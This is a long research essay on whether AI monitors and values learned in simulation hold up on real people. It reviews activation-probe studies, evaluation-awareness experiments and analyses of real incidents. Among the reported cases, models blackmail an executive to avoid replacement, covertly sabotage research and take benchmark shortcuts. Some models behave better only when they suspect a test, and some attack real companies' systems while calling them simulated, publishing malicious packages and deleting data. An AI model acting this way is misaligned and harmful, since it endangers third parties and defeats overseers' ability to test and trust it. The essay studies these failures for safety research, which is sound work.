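Nobody has yet trained a probe for harm on an agent trained in simulation and then tested the probe on real people. The nearest result from robotics is in *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which used linear probes to detect when a robot was failing at a task. The AUROC was 0.788 on simulated tasks and 0.78 on real ones, so linear probes can work about equally well in both domains. However, these probes tracked the robot's progress through its task, not harm.

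The most relevant evidence comes from language models. Researchers often train probes on conversations written by an AI, which serve as the simulation, and test them on conversations with real people. One important weakness of this analogy is that the language model itself learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so only the probe is new to real cases, whereas the village agent's whole network would be new to them and might not represent real injuries at all. Probes on the village agent would therefore probably transfer less well than the language-model results suggest.

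In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write some conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences and others in which it could not. They trained probes to distinguish the two kinds using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, then tested the probes on six other datasets. Five contained natural text, including medical records and people's conversations with chatbots, and one was synthetic. The mean AUROC was above 0.91.

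However, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a threshold where 1% of low-stakes cases set off a false alarm. The best monitor that used a full language model detected 55%, but McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the best language model given only a prompt. The synthetic conversations were still useful when the researchers had 256 such examples. The village agent's developers might likewise need only a few dozen real photographs to repair a probe. This would help them read the agent's internal activity but would not change how the agent responds to real people.

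The probe also made mistakes that seem to come from reacting to individual words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers removed the word "emergency". They had tried to prevent this by filtering out training examples that a simple word count could classify. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than to detect high stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with those labels.

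### Replies that could hurt someone

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied a concept closer to the village agent's: whether an assistant's reply could harm a person who followed it. Three of the four test sets paired each question with a harmful and a harmless reply. A probe that responded only to the topic would therefore score 0.5 on them, much as an agent that relies on the surroundings would fail a matched-scene test.

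Probes trained on 590 generated conversations reached an average AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91, depending on which language model had written them, when the instructions for writing them described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Most of the improvement came early, with probes trained on only 80 conversations scoring 0.01 to 0.06 lower. Probes trained on real examples from the test sets reached at least 0.98, so the network contained nearly all the information needed. Probes trained on generated conversations did not capture all of it, and generating more conversations of the same kind did not close the gap.

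Checkervarty also tested whether a probe trained on one kind of case worked on the others. For harmful replies, the typical AUROC was 0.86 when all the cases were generated and 0.75 when they were all real. Part of the difference may be due to the amount of training data, since there were about 150 generated examples of each kind but only 44 to 134 real ones. Cases generated by a language model may also resemble each other more than real cases do. The same would apply to simulated accidents, so if a probe trained on villagers who fell off roofs also recognised villagers who had been burned, the developers could easily overestimate how well it would recognise different kinds of real injury.

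### A short signal in a long input

A probe can also fail when something unrelated to its concept changes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A linear probe missed 13.69% of the attacks in short prompts and 99.13% of those hidden in very long prompts full of ordinary computer code.

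The probe scores every token, or piece of a word, and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activity at token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack scores 5 and every ordinary token scores −1. In a prompt with 100 ordinary tokens, the average is 2 and the probe raises an alarm. With 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the attack has practically no effect on it.

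Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but lets a single harmless token cause a false alarm. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments averages scores over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on about 1% of long harmless prompts, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

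A probe for the village agent would face the same problem if it averaged over a whole image or a whole day. An injured man at the far end of a crowded market occupies a small part of the agent's view, and his fall may last a second. The developers could easily miss the problem if their simulated test scenes always showed the injured person alone and close up.

### Attempts to make probes transfer better

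Most recent attempts restrict what a probe can use, to try to remove features specific to the training data. Yoo and Skapars found the 100 directions in which the model's activity varied most across the training data, then asked a language model to describe what each seemed to represent and judge whether it would still matter in other settings. Restricting the probe to the 19 most promising directions raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for insider trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging.

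To see how much improvement was possible, they also chose directions using labelled examples from the test datasets, which gave 0.929 and 0.832. The method without those examples closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on the other. It did worse on sandbagging, which differed more from the training data, and an agent meeting the real world for the first time would probably be an even harder case.

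Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, restricted their probes differently, to the three directions in which a language model's activity varied most between characters it played. Some characters were deceptive, such as a spin doctor, and others were honest, such as a fact checker. The restricted probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The village's developers could copy the idea by having villagers suffer many kinds of harm, finding what the agent's responses had in common, and training the probe on that.

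Methods that need their training data to cover the test data still have trouble with real cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that researchers can move from one model to another. When both the model and the dataset changed, a probe for harmful content scored 65.1 when trained on curated prompts and tested on real conversations, and 79.6 in the other direction. In robotics, *VLaRL* (2026) maps the representations of simulated images towards those of real images. This requires real images, which a sealed agent would not have seen.

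### Why most alarms would be false

Developers might also want to leave a probe running after release, as a monitor. Its false alarms then become much more important, because real injuries are rare. Suppose the probe performs as well as the one built by McKenzie and colleagues, with 43% detection and 1% false alarms, and one scene in 1,000 contains an injured person. Among 100,000 scenes, 100 contain an injury and the probe detects 43 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 scenes. The share of alarms that are true is

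$$\frac{43}{43 + 999} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. The 57 injuries that the probe missed do not appear among the alarms at all.

Balanced test sets can make a probe's alarms seem much more reliable than they would be when injuries are rare. In the test sets used by McKenzie and colleagues, half the cases were high-stakes. With that mixture, 43 of every 44 alarms (about 98%) from the same probe at the same threshold would be true. If only one scene in 1,000 contained an injury, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be true.

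A common remedy is to use the probe as a first filter and send uncertain cases to a slower, more accurate monitor. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language model this way produced fewer errors than the language model alone, while using the language model for less than a tenth of cases. The village agent's developers could have people review the alarms, but finding 43 injuries would take 1,042 reviews, and the reviewers might get bored and stop paying attention.

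The same arithmetic applies to the agent's own readout. If the agent detected injuries at these rates, it would stop to help about 23 uninjured people for every injured person it helped, and would walk past more than half of the injured.

### Recording the thought assessors

A brain-like agent has an advantage here, because its thought assessors already read out its world model. The engineers chose what each assessor's score would mean, so they can record the scores without labelled examples. They don't need a control task to check that a probe is reading a concept from the agent's activity rather than learning it from the labels, and they know from the design that the steering part receives the scores.

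The recording would also stay useful for longer than a probe trained before release, because the steering part keeps correcting the assessors as the agent learns. The assessors' lines keep roughly the same meaning wherever those corrections are still right.

The developers would still need probes for the world model, since a low assessor score does not explain itself. Suppose the agent walks past a real injured person:

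| Probe for injury in the world model | Assessor score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Low | The agent has not recognised the injury |
| Positive | Low | The agent recognises the injury, but the assessor does not respond to it |
| Positive | High | Something after the assessor prevents action, as in a gated value |
| Negative | High | The assessor is responding to another feature, or the probe has missed the injury |

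A single line may not correspond to concern for people, either. A high cringe score at the sight of a real injury could lead the agent to help, or to look away and hurry past. The developers would have to record the scores on all the relevant lines together and learn from simulated scenes which combinations lead to help. They could then check whether real scenes produce the same combinations, and erase or add individual scores to see which ones affect the agent's decision.

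## Experiments that change whether the agent takes a scene to be real

An agent may recognise an injured man, have a high assessor score for him, and still walk past because the value affects its actions only in scenes it takes to be real, or only in those it takes to be simulated. To find such a gated value, testers keep the scene fixed and change only the evidence about whether it is real.

Suppose the village agent has learned that there are two worlds, and that its screen can show either. Testers play it a recording of a man lying in a road and give it a button that calls for help. Half the time a caption places the man in the village, and half the time in a street outside the simulation. The testers also use a harmless version, in which the man is repairing a cart. Here are some invented results:

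| Caption | Calls for help, harmful version | Calls for help, harmless version | Effect of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the village | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Outside the simulation | 35% | 15% | 20 points |

The size of the gate is the difference between the two effects:

$$G = (p_{\text{harm, sim}} - p_{\text{safe, sim}}) - (p_{\text{harm, real}} - p_{\text{safe, real}})$$

Here $G$ is 60 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points if each cell has 100 independent scenes. A test that used only the village caption would show an effect of 80 points and make the agent look excellent. A test that used only real scenes would show an effect of 20 points, but testers could not tell whether the agent had failed to see the injuries or had seen them and done nothing. The fixed-scene test distinguishes between these explanations because the picture is the same under both captions, so poor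 perception cannot explain the difference.

A $G$ near zero is harder to interpret, since the agent may not have read or believed the caption. The testers need to check separately what the agent believed, for example by using a probe or asking it afterwards where the man was.

Experimenters also have to choose which of the agent's beliefs to change. A scene can be simulated, staged by actors, or watched by judges, and the right response differs between them. Ignoring an actor who is not hurt is harmless, but helping only when somebody is watching is a serious fault. Nearly all the experiments so far study evaluation awareness in language models, which is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. They often do not separate this from the belief that the people involved are fictional.

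### Sorting runs by what the model said

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. Claude Opus 4 played an agent that handled email at a fictional company. It read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers added a notice that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and told it to work out which before acting.

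In 500 runs, the model said the situation was real in 107 and blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. It said it was in an evaluation in 324 and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. In the other 69, it did not commit to either view.

The gap of almost 49 points may not be due entirely to the model's belief, because the researchers did not assign that belief. They sorted the runs by what the model had said, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, reading the emails more carefully in some runs might have led the model both to notice how contrived they were and to think harder about the ethics. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

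The researchers did choose which runs included the notice, and the figures suggest that it mattered a lot. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its goal also conflicted with the company's. With it, the rate was at most 30%, even if the model blackmailed him in all 69 uncommitted runs. Every version already told the model to think before acting, so extra reflection probably does not explain the whole drop. Anthropic suggests that the model normally assumed the situation was real and considered the alternative only when prompted.

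The pattern does not hold for every model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models as research agents on a fictional project that gave them grounds to object. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly interfered with the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. These samples are too small to show whether voicing suspicion made a difference, but they do show that a model can suspect a test and misbehave anyway. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney*, which placed opportunities for misconduct in real codebases, found that evaluation awareness usually suppressed misconduct, but it also found notable exceptions.

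### Changing the evidence

Researchers can control more directly whether a model believes a scene is real by editing what it reads or thinks. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed thoughts about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such thoughts from another run.

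*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment that is the closest to the caption test. The experiment used a coding task with a tempting improper shortcut, and added one line to the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

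The task was the same with and without the line, so this is better evidence of a gate than the blackmail comparison. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint about what the examiners wanted. A control line saying that the benchmark measured speed would help separate the effect of a hint from that of a gate. The result for Fable 5.1 is ambiguous because being in a test may not have affected its behavior, or it may have already taken the task to be a test without the line.

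Fable 5.2 took improper shortcuts on few of peralice's other purpose-built tasks, but it did exploit flaws in an ordinary coding benchmark. peralice's impression is that it does this sort of thing about as often as Claude Opus 5.5. If so, its good record on the purpose-built tasks may depend partly on recognising that they are purpose-built. These results concern cheating, but a model could cheat only when unobserved and still care about injured people in every setting.

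### Changing the represented domain

A caption works only if the agent believes it, but changing the network's internal activity avoids this problem. In the three-unit layer used earlier, the activity was (1, 1, 0) for an injured villager and (1, 1, 1) for a real injured person, and the gated agent helped only when the third unit was below 0.5. The direction for the domain is $v = (0, 0, 1)$. Subtracting it from the activity for the real person gives (1, 1, 0), and the gated agent helps. Adding it to the activity for the villager gives (1, 1, 1), and the gated agent does not help, while an agent without the gate still does.

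The second change is especially useful because it needs no injured person, real or staged. The developers could estimate $v$ from harmless scenes by subtracting the network's average activity for scenes in the village from its average for matching photographs of people at work. They could then add $v$ during simulated accidents. The robot policies that Lei and colleagues studied kept the simulated and real domains almost perfectly distinguishable, so the agent's network probably contains the information needed to estimate $v$. The estimated direction might also include incidental features of photographs, such as grain, and an agent that stopped helping might just be confused. The testers would therefore need the same controls as when adding a harm direction.

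Anthropic tried a version of this on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. One reason for concern was that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how researchers collected 14 directions that might represent such awareness. To get one, they took the model's activity at the end of a sentence that introduced a fictional scenario and subtracted its activity at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activity into many separate features. One of these ten features was labeled "Living in a simulation or dream".

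The researchers then pushed the model's activity away from each direction in turn while it worked through honeypots, which are scenes that offer a tempting chance to misbehave. They also used two other sets of tests:

| Test | Unaltered model mentions a test | Unaltered model misbehaves | Highest rate with a direction inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
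| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Inhibiting ten random features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour on the honeypots, so the increase to 8–9% seems to depend on which directions the researchers chose. However, that increase is the largest of 14 results, and most of the others were between 0 and 5%. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same honeypots when unaltered. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness and had also improved for other reasons. The financial crime result supports the claim that other reasons contributed, because Sonnet 4.5 behaved well there although it seldom mentioned a test.

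Inhibiting the directions increased misbehaviour more in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 than in the later one, in some cases beyond the rate for Claude Sonnet 4. A test of one version may therefore give the wrong size for this effect in the next.

In one example from a separate set of simulated conversations, the model managed mining equipment and had instructions to maximise production while putting responsible conduct first. It then found that toxic runoff was reaching villages downstream. The unaltered model said that this looked like a test and declined to play the part. When the feature for "fake or suspicious content" was inhibited, the model kept maximising production after a clinic reported 47 poisoned patients. This is a single pair of conversations, and the unaltered model did nothing for the patients either. Its refusal is weak evidence of concern for them, since it refused to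 take part in the scene at all.

The intervention may also have changed more than the model's belief about whether the scene was real. A direction for "test" could contain some of the model's representation of ethics, and pushing the model along it may have damaged its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers note that one altered model, unusually, deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it aloud. They also adjusted the strength of the intervention by hand to make the effects as visible as possible, so the percentages do not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

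The village agent's developers could check the method on a model with a known gate. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation for a similar project. The developers could train a copy of their agent to help only villagers, then see whether adding the domain direction exposed the gate. If the method missed a gate they had installed themselves, finding no gate in the original agent would be weak evidence that it had none.

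### Awareness in newer models

Evaluation awareness has already made some tests unusable. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results from its blackmail and related scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, but better scores are hard to interpret if newer models also recognise the scenarios as tests more easily.

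More realistic scenes can make tests harder for probes to distinguish from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compared test conversations with real use of its coding tool. Probes could distinguish fully invented conversations from real ones, but not tests built from real work sessions from the sessions themselves. When the model was asked afterwards how realistic each conversation seemed, its ratings did separate the tests built from real sessions but failed on invented tasks that ran with real tools, so neither measure would have been enough alone. The model mentioned a possible test in about 6% of conversations, and Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

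Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are even more aware of being tested. Anthropic announced them on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 6% for Sonnet 5 is not comparable because it counts only awareness that the model put into words.

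The 43% does not measure a gate. As cheema objects, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model might respond to a suspected test by checking its arithmetic twice, which would count towards the 43% but do no harm. The experiment with the added line measures the direction and size of the effect, but for only one task.

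### Agents that have never heard of a simulation

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell proposes that agents raised in a simulation should never realise they are in one, and should probably lack even the concepts needed to form the idea. They would then not know that anyone was judging them.

One of his two main reasons is that an agent that does not expect judgement has no motive to perform for the judges. The other is that the judges' scores never enter the simulated world, so the agent cannot learn from them and its training does not reward looking good. Judges could also read the agent's thoughts without giving it a reason to disguise them.

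This would be an advantage over today's language models, which learn about AI testing from their training data. Anthropic found that several of the features it linked to evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 became more active on tests of misbehaviour as training went on. An agent in Cannell's world would know no other life, so it would treat a villager's accident as an ordinary event and have no reason to behave better than usual.

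An agent that doesn't know it is in a simulation can still learn a gated value, because the gate needs only a cue that differs between the simulation and the real world. For example, the agent could learn to help figures with the smooth skin and familiar voices of villagers, and then ignore everyone it met outside.

It may also be hard to keep an agent from suspecting that its world is unreal or a test. People wondered whether life was a dream, or a trial set by a god, long before anyone built a computer. One of the features that Anthropic inhibited in Sonnet 4.5 was labelled "Lessons or tests from fate or God". Simulating a fantasy world with magic seems particularly risky, because an agent that has watched a wizard conjure an illusory person already knows that a person can be unreal. If villagers in that world also believe in gods who reward kindness, the agent may expect to be judged.

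Another objection is that making the simulation more realistic weakens containment. A small village might reveal that an agent is cruel to its neighbours, but it cannot show how the agent treats distant strangers or rival groups. A world with few resources might also produce a less ambitious agent than ours would. Adding cities, foreign peoples and vast resources would make the test more informative, but it would also reveal more about our world to the agent and give it more chances to find flaws in the simulation. For example, the agent might start a project so large that the simulator could not compute the result.

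Cannell sees less of a conflict. He argues that testing alignment needs no more realism than developing intelligence does, though it does need enough other agents and enough variety among them. He would give the simulated world physics in which minds are not made of matter and computers cannot work, and populate it with simple background characters. This is reasonable for testing a design, but less convincing for an agent that the developers intend to release, because that agent has to care about people whose minds depend on brains and can be impaired by concussion, sedation or dementia. An agent from a world where minds are separate from bodies might not understand that a blow to the head can change who someone is.

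### Meeting the question after release

An agent raised in a simulated village without knowing it was simulated will eventually find out if it is released. Language models have read about simulations and tests, so researchers can find a model's representation of them and see what happens when they change it. The village agent would have no such representation. Its developers could alter the cues it uses to tell photographs from village scenes, but they could not measure how it would respond to believing that its childhood was simulated, because it would never have formed that belief.

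Developers could tell a copy of the agent the truth and repeat the fixed-scene test. Because the agent is software, they could start many copies from the same state and vary how each one finds out, which they cannot do with a human. One copy might get a patient explanation, another might work it out from an old email, and another might hear it from a stranger who mocks it for having loved simulated villagers. Comparing them would show whether the agent's concern persists however it learns the truth, or only when somebody tells it kindly.

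But a copy that knows its first world was simulated has good reason to suspect that its second is too. It would be as suspicious of every later test as a language model is, so the developers would lose the main benefit of raising it unaware of the simulation. The released agent could also doubt that the real world is real. It might behave well for years in case its makers were still watching, or it might decide that the people around it were also software and did not matter.

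How dangerous that doubt is depends on the form of the gate. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that an injured man is real. If it helps only when it thinks a scene is more likely real than not, it will walk past him. If it weights his injury by the chance that he is real, it will still help whenever the harm it could prevent is more than ten times what it would lose by stopping. Anthropic's written guidelines for Claude, which cheema quotes, similarly tell it to act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. The developers could test which form the gate takes in the copies by giving them evidence of varying strength that a scene is simulated, and checking whether their willingness to help drops gradually or all at once.

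## When models met real systems and called them simulated

In 2026, several of Anthropic's language models reached and attacked the systems of real organisations after Anthropic had told them they were in an offline exercise. The models had to judge whether the situation was real, though nobody had planned to test them on this. Anthropic kept full records of their actions and written reasoning, so researchers could later study whether the models had taken those systems to be real or simulated.

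The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, which measure hacking ability by giving a model a fictional scenario in which it has to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag, from another machine. The prompts said the models had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises, the models did have access, and the prompts did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on July 30. A much longer analysis, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on September 9 and added a fourth.

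The village agent's developers hope it will behave the same way in simulation and in the real world. In these exercises, a model's behaviour should have differed between the two, because the task was to attack a fictional company's computer, and attacking a real company's computer was harmful. A well-behaved model therefore needed a gate that allowed attacks only in simulation, which could work only if the model recognised which domain it was in.

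### Three models and three mistakes

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, and 15 real systems installed it. All 15 most likely belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. One system leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database. Early in the run, the model noted that the website's defences looked like those of the real internet and that publishing there for real would be wrong. In the same reasoning, it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. According to the July account, it concluded this because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' identity, and because it took the date, 2026, as a sign of staging. The authorities and the date were both real. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, so the real date will always seem strange to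 it.

The second incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. After its target machine shut down on a timer, the model searched for it and reached the public internet. It used about 50,000 tokens considering whether this internet was real, ran tests, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. It then broke into a real system that it mistook for another contestant's target. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

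Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag at its fictional target, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It wrote that the website and its users were real but attacked anyway, downloading users' data and deleting an account. When researchers later questioned it at points throughout the attack, 89% of the time it said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it was authorised to access the system. It seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

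| Model | What it took the real systems to be | Whether it checked | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Mostly parts of a simulation | No systematic test | Explained away signs of reality and carried on |
| Internal research model | Parts of a sealed copy of the internet | Tested at length, wrong conclusion | Attacked, then stopped on recognising a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Did not check permission | Carried on |

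The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely. The model never called the systems simulated in its reasoning, but it treated them as part of the exercise in 87% of that reasoning. It also tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so was broken.

These cases do not show how often a model would make such mistakes. Anthropic found them by searching its records for harm, so they would not include a model that reached a real system and stopped at once. They are also not a basis for ranking the models, which had different tasks and evidence and made their mistakes at different points. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but this happened in a single run.

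### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

To find out what had driven the models' behavior, Anthropic resampled the runs. The researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, edited the evidence in it, and let the model continue from there many times. When a continuation lasted several steps, another model generated the systems' replies, so nothing reached the real internet.

They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it to be real. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%, called it simulated in 72%, and not addressed the question in 27%. Asking the copies directly made their task easier, but this explains little of the difference, because when the model took a position during the run, it called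 the evidence real less than 2% of the time.

A better defence of the model is that it had been told there was no internet access, and the copies had not. Somebody with good reason to expect a simulation should indeed need more evidence to change their mind. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{real})}{P(E\mid \text{simulated})}$$

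Suppose the prompt leaves the model 99% sure that it is in a simulation, so the odds that the system is real are 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence that is twice as likely to appear in a real system as in a simulation doubles those odds. After seven such pieces, if they are independent, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of reality. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, so even weak evidence should have added up.

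However, the pieces of evidence are not fully independent, since a good enough copy of the internet would produce all of them. Mythos 5 argued this way, calling its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". But its explanation required an increasingly elaborate copy, and it never systematically tested whether one existed.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as it got closer to publishing the package. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked it about this possibility. It acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to publishing, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package at around action 1,400. The figure jumped to about 40% after the model's working memory filled up for the second time and a summary replaced the earlier record.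 Since a summary adds no new evidence about the world, the model's own accumulated text probably had a large effect on its answers.

When the model did admit some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic says this effect is not large, but it suggests that the model's answers depended partly on its audience.

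### Evidence that changed the words and not the actions

The most informative experiment resembles the fixed-scene test for a gated value. The researchers returned to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and inserted technical signs that the systems were real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. In one continuation, the model wrote that the website "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

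A gate that depends on domain would have changed what the model did, and the rise to 88% shows that the model at least noticed the evidence. But it may not have believed it, since a model can easily write that something may be real without believing so. When the researchers asked afterwards whether its actions could affect real people or systems, the share of answers acknowledging this rose only from 10% to 17%, which is within the margin of error.

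When a single line in the system's output stated that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a copy, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. The model therefore seems to have switched to caution only past a very high threshold, ignoring strong evidence that the system was real and responding only to a plain statement. An agent that weighted possible harm by the chance that the victim was real would have become more cautious much earlier.

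Even plain statements lost their effect quickly. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The effect would be a serious problem for an agent released from a simulation. Developers could tell the agent on its first day that everyone it would meet was real, but the statement might have little influence a week later.

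An incident in Britain supports this. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by the government's UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real volunteer's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. It called the people it targeted "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers were still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

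Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that attack with simulated replies. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

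This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear line stopped the original plan. The text's position may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest output, just before the model acted, while the British edits were in a summary of past work that the model could move on from.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in five of six other models. But when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. The village agent's developers therefore may not be able to predict its actions from interviews. An agent that correctly answers "yes, he is real, and leaving him would harm him" may still walk past him while busy with something else.

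### When the research model stopped

The internal research model came closer to the behaviour Anthropic wanted because it stopped when it recognised a real company. The researchers resampled it from that point, for up to ten actions, to see whether it would stop again. In some runs they also prefilled its reasoning by writing the opening words for it.

| Change | Runs in which the model stopped |
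|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is real | 100% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that it is simulated | 0% |

The model's restraint in the original run was therefore partly luck. How much depends on whether successive chances to stop are independent. If the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, its chance of having stopped after $k$ stretches would be

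$$1-(1-0.055)^k$$

which reaches one half after about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. The model would then usually stop in the end, after doing a good deal more harm. But if a model that carries on once has thereby become more likely to carry on again, as the momentum effect suggests, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The difference between 100% and 0% is good evidence that this model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it was acting in a simulation or the real world. It had some reluctance to attack real companies, which took effect when its reasoning opened with a statement that the company was real. But prefilling is an imprecise test, because a model tends to continue consistently with whatever it seems to have just written. Even the neutral opening raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%. We therefore can't infer from the prefilled results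 how the model would respond to a conclusion it had reached by itself.

The model often reached the wrong conclusion. Fresh copies of it judged 66% of the evidence from its long deliberation to be real, while the original reasoning labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. In 75% of replays of the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed it only clear evidence of reality, it never attacked the real systems, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated.

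Telling the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed made a large difference. With that instruction, it gave up within four turns in every run that started from the shutdown of its target, and within ten turns in 40% of runs that started from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real. Much of the harm may therefore have come from giving the model an impossible task without permission to abandon it.

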